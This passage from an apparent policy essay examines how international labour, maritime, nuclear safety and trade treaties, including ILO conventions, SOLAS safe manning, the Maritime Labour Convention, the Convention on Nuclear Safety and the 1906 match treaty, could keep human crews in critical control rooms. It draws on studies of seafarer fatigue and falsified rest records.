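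Myanmar came before the ILO again after the coup of 2021. In 2023 a second commission called for an end to violence against union leaders, the release of jailed trade unionists and an end to forced labour for the army, according to the union federation IndustriALL. The junta did not comply, and on 5 June 2025 the Conference invoked Article 33 by consensus. The human rights group Fortify Rights (2025) calls this the strongest measure available in the ILO system, but it is only a request that governments, companies and unions make sure their investments, supply chains and sales of goods such as jet fuel don't help the regime.

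Myanmar's labour ministry replied that the decision was politically motivated and would not affect any business, according to Eleven Myanmar's *Ministry of Labour dismisses impact of ILO resolution on Myanmar businesses* (2025). That article mentions only one earlier use of Article 33, in 2000, and omits Belarus. Media Selangor's *Myanmar junta rejects UN labour resolution as politically driven* (2025) correctly calls the Myanmar resolution the third use. A month after the vote, *The fight is not over* (2025), an opinion piece from the regional union body ITUC-Asia Pacific, described the resolution as merely a tool. The union body wants governments to carry out the resolution in full, which the ILO cannot force them to do.

 

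All three uses concerned forced labour or the destruction of free unions. A port that cut its shifts from six people to four would never reach that stage. In the ten-state example, the trade barrier could make the expected loss from secret automation larger than the gain. Ordinary ILO supervision has no such barrier, so a member that automated would keep its gain and occasionally have to explain itself in Geneva. The Maritime Labour Convention is the exception, because inspectors can detain a foreign ship that breaks it.

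### Whether ratification changes anything

Even without sanctions, embarrassment might be enough to make states comply, and researchers have tried to test this by comparing states that ratify ILO conventions with states that don't. These comparisons are hard to interpret because states choose whether to ratify, and those that already comply have the least to lose by ratifying.

In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 40 already staff their ports properly, and 36 of those ratify a staffing convention. Only six of the other 60 ratify, and two of those six then hire enough people to staff their ports properly. Proper staffing is now found in 38 of the convention's 42 members, or 90 per cent, and in four of the 58 countries outside it, or 7 per cent. Most of this gap exists because countries that already staffed their ports properly were more likely to ratify. The convention changed staffing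 in only two countries.

The bias can also make ratification look harmful, since a government criticised for its labour record may ratify to quiet its critics. A better test follows the same countries over time and compares the change in practice in those that ratified with the change in similar countries that did not. Even this fails if a new government both ratifies and reforms, since the change of government would then explain both.

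Studies of whether ratifying ILO conventions improves labour conditions have produced mixed and mostly discouraging results. David Strang and Patricia Chang (1993) found that ratifying social security conventions was associated with higher welfare spending in industrialised countries between 1960 and 1980. Robert Flanagan's *Globalization and Labor Conditions* (2006) found that ratification had no effect of its own on working conditions after controlling for the kind of country that ratifies. Bernhard Boockmann (2010) similarly found that the conventions on minimum working age did not seem to put more children in school. Dursun Peksen and Robert Blanton (2017) found that workers' rights were, if anything, worse in states that had ratified, and suggested that ratifying a convention without honouring it can do more harm than not ratifying it.

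None of these studies is about automation, and a staffing floor would be easier to inspect than most of what they measured. Child labour often happens on farms and in homes where no inspector goes, while a country has only a few large ports and one or two grid control rooms. A government that wanted to comply with a staffing floor could do so within months. The studies are more informative about governments that don't want to comply, and ratification alone seems to change very little for them.

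It isn't clear whether anyone has run this kind of test on the Dock Work Convention. The Dutch withdrawal would be a place to start, because Rotterdam competes with Antwerp and Hamburg, whose countries never joined. If the convention had been protecting dockers' jobs, dock employment in Rotterdam should have fallen faster than in the other two ports after 2007. A researcher would have to separate that effect from the financial crisis, which hit all three ports a year later.

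## Crew-size rules for ships and inspection in foreign ports

Almost every large merchant ship carries a document stating the smallest crew it may sail with, and inspectors in foreign ports can ask to see it. This is the closest thing to a worldwide minimum crew requirement, and it comes from regulation 14 in chapter V of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. Governments undertake that their ships will be "sufficiently and efficiently manned" (quoted in the Nippon Foundation's *Ships' manning*). Under IMO's *Resolution MSC.325(90)* (2012), the flag state, where the ship is registered, must set the minimum by a transparent procedure, take IMO's guidance into account and issue a minimum safe manning document.

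The regulation sets no crew numbers. The guidance, Resolution A.1047(27) of 2011, lists factors to consider, such as the ship's size and engines, how often it calls at ports, the limits on working hours and the busiest periods. According to the Nautical Institute's *A Rough Guide to interpreting the Principles of Safe Manning*, no formula converts these factors into a crew size. The list also includes the level of automation, so an owner who installs better machinery can ask for a smaller crew. Someone who wants to keep people in the work would want a fixed minimum crew size.

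The owner first proposes a crew and explains how it would cover the ship's work. Officials at the registry then accept the proposal or ask for more people, and issue a document that lists the number of officers and ratings the ship needs and the qualifications they must have. The manning notice of one such registry, Barbados Maritime's *Bulletin 011* (2026), refers to the IMO guidance and to a table of shipboard working arrangements.

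Governments nearly agreed on a stricter rule. An earlier draft required an "auditable" procedure "in accordance with" the IMO guidance. According to ITF and IFSMA's *Comments on the report of the fifty-sixth session of the Sub-Committee* (2010), a protest from the transport workers' and shipmasters' federations, a working group deleted "auditable" and changed "in accordance with" to "taking into account". France and Britain had asked for an auditable procedure, with support from Ireland, Denmark and Belgium. Without one, two flag states can approve different crews for identical ships, and it is hard to show that either has broken the rule.

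SOLAS solves a problem the ILO had, which was that its old conventions stay in force beside their replacements. The 2012 amendment took effect for all parties about nineteen months after adoption because silence counted as consent. Blocking it would have required objections from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A treaty on control rooms could copy this procedure, but perhaps not the way it counts votes. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 per cent of the world's tonnage, so with a few allies they could block a crewing rule that the shipowners they serve disliked.

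### Flags that compete for ships

Shipowners can choose where to register, and registries earn fees and taxes from the ships they attract. *A Culture of Adjustment*, a World Maritime University study (Baumler, De Klerk and colleagues, 2020), argues that this pushes flag states towards approving the smallest crews they can. A port inspector who had worked for several flag states told the researchers that officials were supposed to verify the owner's proposed crew size but usually just agreed to it. A former official in a European administration said he refused one proposal and came under pressure from several sides, including the threat of legal trouble. He eventually approved a crew he thought too small, on condition that the ship didn't sail at night.

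The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but the phrase has no official interpretation (Nautilus Federation, *The Global Seafarer*, 2026). The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) lists 48 flags of convenience, its term for registries that attract foreign owners with low taxes and lax rules. Gambia's registry had no tankers in 2023 and more than 35 by early 2025. This shows how quickly a registry can grow, but it is weak evidence about crew sizes, because nearly all of those tankers were under sanctions or suspected of carrying sanctioned cargo.

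Some owners employ more people than the document requires. *Delivering on Seafarers' Rights*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, reports that 98 per cent of companies exceed the minimum "when trading conditions require it", though companies may interpret that condition differently. Since 2015 the international safety management code has also directed companies to crew ships for all aspects of safe operation. Maritime Professional's *LR Alert* (2014) notes that the official minimum may therefore not be enough.

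### One ship, two officers

On a hypothetical coastal cargo ship, a master and a chief officer share the bridge watch, six hours on and six hours off. The ship calls at three ports a week, and each arrival and departure needs both of them for two hours. In port they split the cargo watch the same way. Apart from the length of the watches, the hours below are guesses.

| Work in a week | Hours for each officer |
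|---|---|
| Watches, 12 hours a day | 84 |
| Arrivals and departures during off-watch time | 6 |
| Reporting 15 minutes early for 14 watches | 3.5 |
| Planning voyages and correcting charts | 3 |
| Drills and safety meetings | 1.5 |
| Cargo papers, crew matters and maintenance checks | 5 |
| Total | 103 |

International rules require at least 10 hours of rest in any 24 hours and 77 in any seven days, which allows a 14-hour working day and a 91-hour week. An exception allows 98 hours a week for two weeks at a time. These officers work 103 hours a week, 12 over the ordinary limit and 5 over the exceptional one. Their watches alone take up 84 hours.

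Every day they also break the rule that at least one rest period must last six hours without a break, because an officer who reports 15 minutes early gets only five and three quarters. Some companies alternate watches of seven and five hours instead, which makes one of the breaks longer. A shipowner's representative recommended this to Baumler and colleagues, but a participant from a non-governmental organisation objected that it satisfies the rules but does not solve the fatigue problem.

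A third watchkeeping officer would cut each person's watches to 56 hours a week. If all three worked every arrival and departure and shared the paperwork, each would work about 74 hours. That is well below the 91 hours allowed under the minimum-rest rules, but a country may choose to limit working hours instead, and that limit is 72. IMO members have discussed banning the two-watch system and decided against it.

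### Whether the crews and the records are real

The two officers could ask for help, refuse some of the work or record fewer hours than they worked. Baumler and colleagues interviewed 81 people, including seafarers, shipowners' representatives, port inspectors and accident investigators, and found that under-recording was widespread. Of the 20 seafarers, 17 blamed this on crews that were too small. The researchers chose their interviewees for a range of views, so these figures can't show how common the practice is.

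*Quantifying an Inconvenient Truth* (Bhatia, Baumler and colleagues, 2024), a later and more informative survey from the same university, analysed 6,304 valid responses collected online in 2022. Seafarers worked 74.9 hours a week on average, which is legal under the rest rules, so the violations probably come from bad days and busy weeks.

| Finding | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|
| Exceed the limits at least once a month | 88.3% |
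| Exceed them more than ten times a month | 16.5% |
| Sometimes adjust their records after exceeding the limits | 64.3% |
| Say there are too few crew for the workload | 87.6% |
| Say new technology has not eased the workload | 65.8% |

Four in five respondents agreed that crews adjust records to avoid trouble at inspections, and three in four agreed that they do so to avoid trouble with the company. About half said that when a ship reports too many hours, the company tells the crew to change the record. Only 22 per cent said the company sends more crew. Most of those who used recording software said it warned them when they exceeded a limit. These warnings also show crews which entries to change.

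The survey relied on volunteers, and tired seafarers may have been more willing to take part. Officers were also heavily overrepresented. The ITF Seafarers' Trust paid for both studies, and its head told Coston, in *Further damning findings on seafarer fatigue*, that it had commissioned the first to address minimum safe manning. The university says the trust did not interfere with the later survey. The results also fit older studies of other samples. In a survey of 340 Latvian junior deck officers, for example, only 31 per cent said they never broke the limits and recorded all their overtime.

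The findings of accident reports are harder to attribute to unhappy volunteers. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2004 British investigation of the *Jackie Moon*, which had the crew its safe manning document required. Investigators found falsified records of hours and took this as a strong sign that the ship couldn't keep to its commercial schedule without breaking the rules. In 2023 British investigators found the same kind of systematic falsification on the *BBC Marmara*.

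Cardiff University's *Fatigue, anxiety and no access to medical care* (2025) reports that fatigue among cargo seafarers has increased despite efforts to monitor their rest. It draws on questionnaires and interviews with 1,240 cargo ship workers. Days before it came out, a cargo ship ran aground in Norway, narrowly missing a house, and the officer on watch told police he had fallen asleep. In February 2026, an IMO sub-committee began reviewing whether the rules on working hours are adequate. *HTW 12* (2026), from the shipowners' association BIMCO, reports that the review will also cover crewing levels and record-keeping and should finish in 2027.

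A minimum staffing rule for control rooms could fail in the same way. If two people had to do three people's work, the easiest thing for everyone would be to falsify the records of rest and monthly drills.

### How a port reaches a ship whose flag never joined

The Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 gives foreign inspectors a way to act on these problems. Unlike other ILO labour conventions, it doesn't depend on slow questioning in Geneva. A ship of 500 gross tonnes or more on international voyages must carry a maritime labour certificate from its flag state and a declaration of how the owner complies. Inspectors in a foreign port normally accept these papers, but they can inspect the ship in more detail if they receive a complaint or have clear grounds to believe that conditions on board break the convention. They can stop the ship from sailing if conditions are clearly hazardous to the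 crew or the breach is serious or repeated.

Under Article V, ships from states outside the convention must not receive more favourable treatment than ships from states inside it. Ships from a state that has not ratified therefore still have to meet the standards in members' ports, but they have no certificate to show. The United States has not ratified the convention, but its Coast Guard inspects American ships on request and issues statements of voluntary compliance that the ships can show abroad.

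The convention needed ratification by at least 30 states with a combined share of at least 33 per cent of the world's gross tonnage, and came into force in August 2013, a year after meeting that threshold. This minimum participation clause was far more protective than the ILO's usual requirement of two ratifications, because it ensured that owners across much of the industry would face the rules at once. More than 100 states, with over 90 per cent of world tonnage, have now ratified the convention, far more than ever joined the Dock Work Convention.

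The ten-state example shows why staying out of such a treaty pays so little. Keeping its operators costs a state 5 and brings it 2 in safety, so the net cost is 3. Let the operators be ships' crews, and let each state's ships trade equally with the other nine. If $k$ of those nine enforce the rule in their ports, an outsider's ships already have to comply on $k/9$ of their voyages, and joining adds only the rest of the cost. If a recognised certificate saves the outsider delays worth 1, joining is better when

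$$3\left(1-\frac{k}{9}\right)<1,\qquad\text{that is, when } k>6.$$

The trade barrier in the earlier example had the same tipping point, but it cost members 1 for every outsider. Port inspections cost them little more than the inspectors' wages, so governments have less reason to back out.

The calculation also makes the convention look stronger on crew sizes than it is. The convention requires enough seafarers on board, but the flag state sets the number in its safe manning document. Under IMO's procedures, inspectors are to accept a crew that matches the document, unless the flag state clearly issued it without regard to the relevant principles. Foreign ports can therefore enforce a low number but can rarely raise it. For ports to enforce a real minimum, a treaty would have to include the number, or a formula for it, in its text.

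### What inspectors find, and what they miss

Port states coordinate inspections through regional agreements. The Paris agreement covers Canada and most of Europe, and the Tokyo agreement covers much of Asia and the Pacific. Members of each group share their results, so a ship can't easily escape scrutiny by calling at another port. In the Paris region, high-risk ships are due for inspection about every six months and low-risk ships every two to three years. A flag's record affects its ships' risk rating, which gives registries a commercial reason to keep bad ships out. That incentive counters the pressure to approve small crews, but only for faults that inspectors can find.

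In recent years roughly 4 per cent of inspections in the Paris region have ended in detention, and the rate in the Tokyo region has usually been somewhat lower. These rates include detentions for all kinds of deficiencies, from fire doors to lifeboats. They are a poor guide to crewing because a ship with an exhausted crew but tidy records is not detained for fatigue.

Baumler and colleagues found that, on crewing and rest, inspectors systematically check only the watch schedule and the record of rest hours. They usually need clear grounds to go further, but the best evidence is in documents they haven't yet opened. A captain told the researchers that his deck log and his rest record were totally different, and that inspectors never compared them. Of 11 inspectors in a focus group, nine said violations were not easy to detect. The other two, both former senior ship's officers, said it was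 easy for someone who knew how to cross-check the records and question the crew.

Inspectors also have little time. One spoke of inspecting three ships in a day, at two or three hours each, and another of a list of about 98 items. Proving that rest hours are false can take an evening, whereas proving that a life raft is out of date takes a moment, and an inspector who holds a ship without proof may face an appeal or a claim for damages. The inspection can also keep the crew from resting. Baumler and colleagues recommend treating any two-watch system as grounds for a detailed inspection. An inspector would then have grounds to inspect the hypothetical coastal ship in detail as soon as they read its timetable.

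Even good detection might not deter every owner. Suppose a third officer costs $80,000 a year and a detention costs $15,000 a day for three days. An owner who went without the officer and was caught once a year would still save $35,000. The Paris agreement's members can ban a ship after repeated detentions, and that threat probably deters owners more than any single detention.

Control-room inspectors could avoid part of this trouble by relying on records that the crew doesn't write. Door-badge logs show who was in the building, and the control system records who acknowledged each alarm. If one person acknowledged every alarm on a shift that officially had four people, an inspector would have clear grounds for a more detailed inspection within minutes. A company could falsify these records too, but it would need to alter several systems consistently.

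### Facilities that never leave home

Port inspection works because a ship has to come to the inspector. The local government can hold a ship in port without asking the flag state's permission, and the cost falls first on the owner. The port state also has its own reason to act, since a ship with a sleeping officer could run aground on its coast. A foreign waterworks stays outside the inspecting government's reach, and its failure would not put that government's own territory at risk.

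Countries could check a neighbour's electricity grid before connecting to it, much as ports inspect foreign ships. In 2017, grid operators in continental Europe signed an agreement on the conditions Ukraine's operator had to meet before they would connect the two systems. The systems were connected in March 2022, earlier than planned because of the Russian invasion. Neighbours could also ask to see a staffed control room and a successful manual drill before they switched on a new line. They would have more leverage before connecting than afterwards, because cutting off a partner could cause shortages on both sides. The method also fails for a country that can do without its neighbours' power.

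Lenders could do a similar job for some waterworks. A development bank might pay out each part of a loan only after its engineers had watched a drill. This would reach countries that need the money, but not the United States or China.

Remote operation gives governments more direct leverage. If a company runs a country's pumps or turbines from a control room abroad, the government can refuse to license the equipment until its inspectors have visited that room. IMO members face a similar issue with autonomous ships, whose crews may work ashore in another country. But where a city runs its own waterworks with its own staff and money, foreign inspectors can enter only if its government invites them.

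## The Convention on Nuclear Safety and peer review

The Convention on Nuclear Safety has set out how governments should run nuclear power stations since 1994, even though each station stays in one country. Every state with a working nuclear power plant except Iran is a member, including the United States, China and Russia. The convention relies on peer review and has no inspectors or penalties.

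### Why the treaty has no penalties

The explosion of a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 spread fallout across much of Europe. Within five months, governments had adopted one convention on warning each other of an accident and another on helping afterwards, but neither dealt with how a country ran its reactors. In the early 1990s Germany and others pressed for binding safety rules, partly because Soviet-designed reactors were still running across eastern Europe. But the countries running them needed the power. Lithuania got most of its electricity from two Chernobyl-type reactors and would hardly have joined a treaty that ordered it to close them.

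Article 6 of the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) is a compromise on old reactors. A state must urgently make all reasonably practicable safety improvements. If it can't bring a reactor up to standard, it should plan to shut it down "as soon as practically possible", though the timing may take into account the country's energy needs and the economic impact. Under that wording, a government could keep an unsafe reactor running for years.

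The treaty, which its preamble calls an "incentive Convention", commits states to principles rather than detailed standards. If states disagree about what the treaty means, they consult at a meeting. A state can leave on a year's notice.

A reactor accident does most of its damage in the country where it happens, so a government has its own reasons to prevent one. In the ten-state example, a state keeps its operators without any treaty if they are worth more to it than they cost. Such a state may still lack knowledge, which other regulators can supply.

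The convention's rule for entry into force was also better designed than the ILO's, which requires two ratifications. The convention needed 22, including 17 from states with at least one reactor that had already run, and it took effect in October 1996.

### What it says about people in control rooms

Article 11(2) requires each state to ensure that every plant has "sufficient numbers of qualified staff" for all safety-related work throughout the plant's life. Staff must have suitable education and up-to-date training. This is existing international law on staffing critical infrastructure, and it binds the states that lead in AI. But it has the same weakness as the duty to crew ships "sufficiently", because each government decides what is sufficient. The staff must be available "in or for" each plant, so some of them could presumably work off site.

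Article 12 requires states to take the "capabilities and limitations of human performance" into account. Advocates of keeping people in the control room could cite it against leaving a single operator to watch a screen all night, while a reactor designer could cite it for automating the job, since people get tired and make mistakes. Article 18 adds that a plant's design must allow for easily manageable operation, with attention to how people and machines work together.

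The treaty covers only land-based civil nuclear power plants, so it does not cover research reactors, floating power stations, or human control of nuclear weapons.

### How a review works

The latest cycle ended with the tenth review meeting, in Vienna from 13 to 24 April 2026. National reports were due by 1 September 2025. Members then had until mid-December to send written questions about each other's reports, and until mid-March to answer. At the meeting, they split into seven country groups, each a mix of states with large nuclear programmes, small ones and none. Every state was supposed to present its report to its group and take further questions. The group, including the state under review, then agreed on the wording of a written review by consensus.

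The results of peer review are mild. ENSI (2026), the Swiss nuclear regulator, reports that Switzerland was given four areas of good performance and one challenge, keeping enough technical experts in the long term. Across all members, the groups recorded 207 areas of good performance, 164 challenges and 57 suggestions. Members are expected to report next time on how they addressed their challenges and suggestions.

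The *Summary Report* (2026) of the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety gives these figures for the 98 members, which are 97 states and Euratom, the European atomic energy body.

| In the 2026 cycle | Number |
|---|---|
| Members that sent no national report | 13 |
| Members that sent it late | 11 |
| Members that asked no written questions | 33 |
| Members that did not attend | 11 |
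| Members that attended but gave no presentation | 8 |
| Written questions | 5,481 |
| Questions never answered | 79 |

The treaty legally requires members to submit a report and attend review meetings, but 15 of the 98 failed to do at least one of these. Thirteen sent no report, and none of the 15 has a nuclear power plant. The states whose reactors could harm their neighbours took part, though China submitted its report late and Bangladesh, which was building its first plant, did not answer the written questions it received. The treaty also allows at most three years between review meetings, but members held none between 2017 and 2023, after the pandemic forced them to postpone the one planned for 2020.

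### The amendment that became a declaration

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed a stricter treaty under which new plants would be designed to avoid releases that contaminate land for a long time, and the same objective would guide improvements at existing plants. That would have meant expensive work on old reactors. In 2014 members voted to send the proposal to a diplomatic conference, over the objections of the United States, Russia and others. American officials argued that ratification would take years and leave members under different rules in the meantime.

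The concern about the Convention's amendment procedure was reasonable, because an amendment takes effect only after three quarters of the members ratify it, which would now mean 74 ratifications. Even then, it binds only the members that have ratified it. SOLAS, the maritime safety convention, avoids most of this problem by treating members that don't object to an amendment as having accepted it.

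In February 2015 the conference dropped the amendment and unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. The declaration keeps the Swiss objective for new plants. For existing ones, it calls for regular safety assessments and "reasonably practicable" improvements, which is close to what Article 6 already required. The declaration isn't legally binding. In 2026 the members reaffirmed it and recorded that their national reports, which they write themselves, confirmed they were following it.

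### A plant under occupation

Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine in March 2022. Before the war it had about 12,000 staff. In February 2024 the IAEA reported that about 4,500 were working there for the Russian operator, which had barred employees of the Ukrainian company. The reactors were shut down and needed fewer people, but this is probably the most serious staffing problem at any plant the treaty covers.

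Peer review could not resolve Russia's occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) says the occupation prevents Ukraine's authorities from exercising effective regulatory control or fully meeting their duties under the treaty. The members' joint summary, which needs consensus and therefore Russia's agreement, mentions only that "one Contracting Party" had lost control of an installation in an armed conflict. It names neither country, and a footnote records that some members disagreed about how to report on the plant. Russia also gave one of the three presentations in a session on strengthening national regulators.

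Reaching an agreed text at the meeting was an achievement. It was possible because everyone accepted that the text would not assign blame.

### Whether the treaty keeps crews in place

American rules are a good test because the United States began with a fixed number of operators. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) studied control-room crews, and in 1983 it adopted a minimum crew size in section 50.54(m) of its regulations. A plant with one running reactor needs four licensed operators on each shift, two of them senior. One senior operator must be in the control room at all times.

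A number like this makes violations easy to see. In October 1993 the senior operator in charge at the Byron plant in Illinois left the control room for a routine tour, and his replacement then went to look at an equipment problem. For about 22 minutes no senior operator was in the room while one reactor was at full power, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23*. The remaining operators hadn't noticed the absence, but nobody had to argue later about whether the crew had been "sufficient".

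The staffing requirement in 50.54(m) fits new designs badly. NuScale, an American company, designed a plant with up to twelve small reactors run from one control room, but the table in 50.54(m) doesn't cover more than two reactors per control room. The NRC first accepted six operators for all twelve, and in 2021 it accepted three. This change is smaller than it looks, because the twelve reactors together would have produced about 600 megawatts, less than many single reactors with a required crew of four.

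NuScale needed special treatment from the NRC. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that under Part 53, a set of rules for new reactors that took effect in April 2026, a company can propose its own crew size without an exemption. If safety depends on human action in an accident, the company must support its proposal with an analysis of how the crew would cope. If the reactor can get through an accident without human action, the company needs only enough operators to monitor it continually and to keep someone responsible at all times, according to *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations. These operators must be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they are working. Only licensed people may work the controls. Once the NRC approves a staffing plan, the company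 has to keep to it, so Part 53 still sets a minimum crew, but a separate one for each plant.

Another NRC proposal, *Proposed Part 57*, covers microreactors, which produce from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts. It would allow remote and autonomous operation and replace full-time resident inspectors with targeted visits. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet.

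| American rule | Who proposes the crew size | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Section 50.54(m), 1983 | Nobody; the number is in the rule | Four for one running reactor |
| NuScale's special terms, 2021 | The designer | Three for up to twelve small reactors |
| Part 53, if safety depends on human action | The company | What its analysis supports |
| Part 53, if it does not | The company | Enough for continual monitoring |
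| Part 57, proposed in 2026 | The company | Possibly one for a fleet |

The older minimum still applies to the existing large plants. The NRC proposed a separate overhaul of the rules for those plants in July 2026, and the main changes listed in it do not include control-room crews. But the United States could report the staffing in every row of this table to its peers as "sufficient". The change may even be safe, because a reactor that cools itself has less need of a crew. Article 11(2) exists to prevent radiation accidents, so a treaty meant to keep people in charge of the power supply would have to state that purpose.

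The reviews are also poorly timed. American officials finished *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) in August 2025, before Part 53 was final. The NRC published the Part 57 proposal on 1 May 2026, a week after the review meeting closed, and a presidential order requires a final rule by 23 November. The next review meeting is in April 2029. The NRC expects to issue some operating licences within 6 to 12 months of accepting an application, so unattended reactors could be running before other governments formally review the rule that allowed them.

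Approving crews plant by plant also takes more judgement than checking a number, and the NRC is losing experienced people. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*, commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the staff who had left were the most senior and that interns and fellows would replace them. Article 8 of the convention requires a regulator to have adequate staff, but again gives no number for "adequate".

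Canada's regulations require a sufficient number of qualified workers, and the regulator sets a minimum for each power plant in connection with its licence. There has never been a national crew table. The company must work out which emergency would need the most people and then show in exercises that its smallest shift could handle it. This is close to the tested manual fallback described earlier, and arguably better than a fixed number, because a crew of the required size would still fail if it had never practised. Canada has also let very small university research reactors, called SLOWPOKE, run unattended with remote monitoring, but they produce only about 20 kilowatts of heat, so little can go wrong. A company that wants to run a remote power reactor without staff on site would have to make its own safety case, and the treaty would not make that easier or harder.

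At the 2026 meeting, members called human oversight and competence "essential" for checking AI systems used in work related to nuclear safety, but didn't say how many people that would take. They also agreed to consider which new types of reactor the treaty should cover, so microreactors may not all face review.

### Candour without consequences

The best argument for peer review is its wide participation. The Convention on Nuclear Safety covers nearly all nuclear power plants, and seven more states joined between the last two review meetings. By comparison, most of the world's busiest container ports are outside the Dock Work Convention. The debates on nuclear safety are confidential, so a regulator can admit that it is short of inspectors without making it public. The reviews also produce thousands of written questions from people who do the same job, more than most governments would otherwise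 get.

Critics answer that the reviewers read about a plant but don't visit it. IAEA teams do visit, but only by invitation. Governments submit the reports, and unions can't submit their own accounts, as they can at the ILO. The members themselves noted in 2026 that different country groups judged performance by different methods.

Japan is the hardest case for defenders of the convention's peer review system. Article 8 requires an effective separation between the nuclear regulator and anyone promoting nuclear power. Japan had been a party since the treaty took effect, but its safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted the industry. Japan created an independent regulator only in 2012, after the Fukushima accident. Four review meetings had taken place before the accident, but the treaty contained no means of forcing Japan to act sooner.

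The European Union made closing Eastern Europe's most dangerous reactors a condition of membership for Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria, and helped to pay for it. Lithuania shut its second Chernobyl-type reactor at the end of 2009, fifteen years after the convention's compromise on old reactors. Peer review may have helped the three countries run the reactors more safely in the meantime, but they closed them because they wanted EU membership more than they wanted to keep the reactors.

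The choice between candour and pressure would be easier for a staffing treaty than for reactor safety as a whole, because the number of qualified people on a shift and the date of the last manual drill are not embarrassing engineering secrets. Members could publish those figures in a common format and keep the discussion of weaknesses confidential, but they would need to agree to this at the start. By the 2026 meeting, only 12 of the Convention's 98 members had put their national reports on the IAEA's public website, and any member could still object to the publication of its own report.

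## What trade bans and carbon border charges did to participation

Trade measures tie something a government wants to a rule it would rather avoid, much like the offer of EU membership that led Lithuania to close its reactors, but on a smaller scale. Three cases offer some evidence on whether this works: a 1906 treaty on matches, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, and the carbon charge that the European Union now puts on imports. None is a clean experiment, because other pressures were also pushing governments in the same direction.

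### Matches that poisoned the people who made them

White phosphorus let a match strike on any rough surface. It also entered match workers' jaws through decayed teeth and killed the bone, causing a disease known as phossy jaw. The French state ran the country's match industry and had to compensate sick workers. Its experts found a harmless substitute, and France banned white phosphorus in 1897, according to the US Bureau of Labor (1910). The president of an American match company put the extra cost of the substitute at less than 5 per cent.

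Exporters were still afraid to accept a ban before their competitors did. Sweden banned the sale of poisonous matches at home but let its factories make them for export. Members of its parliament who opposed a full ban argued that acting without an international agreement would cripple the export trade. Belgian manufacturers said in 1895 that they would welcome a ban as soon as other countries adopted one.

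In 1905 a conference in Bern agreed to ban white phosphorus matches on the condition that every state there and Japan assented, according to the British politician Charles Dilke in Hansard (1905). A year later the negotiators dropped that condition, and seven states signed. The treaty, which Britain published in UK Treaty Series' *Accession of the United Kingdom to the International Convention* (1909), required members to ban the manufacture, import and sale of the matches, and set no minimum number of members. The joining dates below come from Verdragenbank's *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus*, an entry in the Dutch treaty database.

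| Country | Situation before it joined | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | No match industry | 1907 |
| Denmark | National ban since 1874 | 1908 |
| France | National ban since 1897 | 1908 |
| Switzerland | Decided on a ban in 1898 | 1908 |
| Netherlands | Decided on a ban in 1901 | 1908 |
| Germany | Had decided on a ban | 1908 |
| Britain | Passed a ban the month it joined | 1908 |
| Italy | Large match industry | 1910 |
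| Sweden | Made them only for export | 1920 |
| Japan | Large exporter to Asia | 1921 |
| Belgium | Makers wanted others to ban them too | 1922 |

Most of the founders gave up little by signing. This is the same selection problem that makes the ILO's ratification figures hard to read.

The import ban explains part of the pattern. Suppose a box of matches costs 100 to make with white phosphorus and 105 without it. To sell in a member state, foreign rivals have to spend 105 too because of the ban, so a local factory is at no disadvantage. When that factory exports to a country outside the treaty, it still has to spend 105 while its rivals spend 100. The ban therefore protects members' home markets but not their exports to non-members, and exports mattered to Sweden and Japan. Japan's main customers were China, Hong Kong, Singapore, India and Korea, so a ban in Europe had little effect on its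 exports.

India joined the treaty on phosphorus in matches at the end of 1919, Japan in 1921 and China in 1923. Japan may have joined because it was about to lose the Indian market. But in 1919 the International Labour Conference had also urged all its members to join, and the New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924) credited that appeal with giving the treaty "a great fillip". We can't tell from the dates which of these led Japan to join.

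In Britain, trade seems to have mattered less than evidence. In 1906 the government told its delegates not to sign, as the home secretary confirmed in Hansard (1906). It was relying on strict factory rules instead, but workers kept falling ill, and in December 1908 Parliament voted unanimously for a ban. The company that held the British licence for the substitute let its competitors use it on the same royalty terms, so no firm gained an advantage from the new law.

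### How the United States acted without joining

The United States never joined the match treaty, but it still eliminated the matches the treaty banned. *Kindling a Flame under Federalism* (Moss 1994) reports that nearly everyone involved supported a ban, but no state wanted to act first for fear of driving its factories across the border. The federal government had no power to regulate production within a state, but it could tax.

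U.S. Congress' *An Act To provide for a tax upon white phosphorus matches* (1912) taxed manufacturers two cents per hundred matches. It banned imports of white phosphorus matches from 1913 and exports from 1914. Every shipment of imported matches needed a certificate from the government of the country where they were made, satisfying the US Treasury that they were not white phosphorus matches. *Matchmakers' "phossy jaw" eradicated* (1996) calls the tax prohibitive and attributes the disease's eradication partly to the safe substitute for white phosphorus.

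Congress could solve the problem because it had authority over the competing states, but no body has the same authority over countries. The certificate is easier to copy, and it worked without a treaty. It was also easy to check because a chemist could test a match on the dock.

The American case also shows that a trade rule can achieve more than its membership suggests. The treaty barred poisonous matches and admitted safe ones, whether or not they came from a member country. An American factory that used the safe substitute could sell in Switzerland whether or not the United States had signed, so there was little commercial reason to sign. If a staffing rule worked the same way, it could keep crews at work without gaining many ratifications.

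### The ozone treaty's trade bans

The Montreal Protocol treated outsiders more harshly. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers, because they destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption of these chemicals in 1986. It came into force on 1 January 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for more than 80 per cent.

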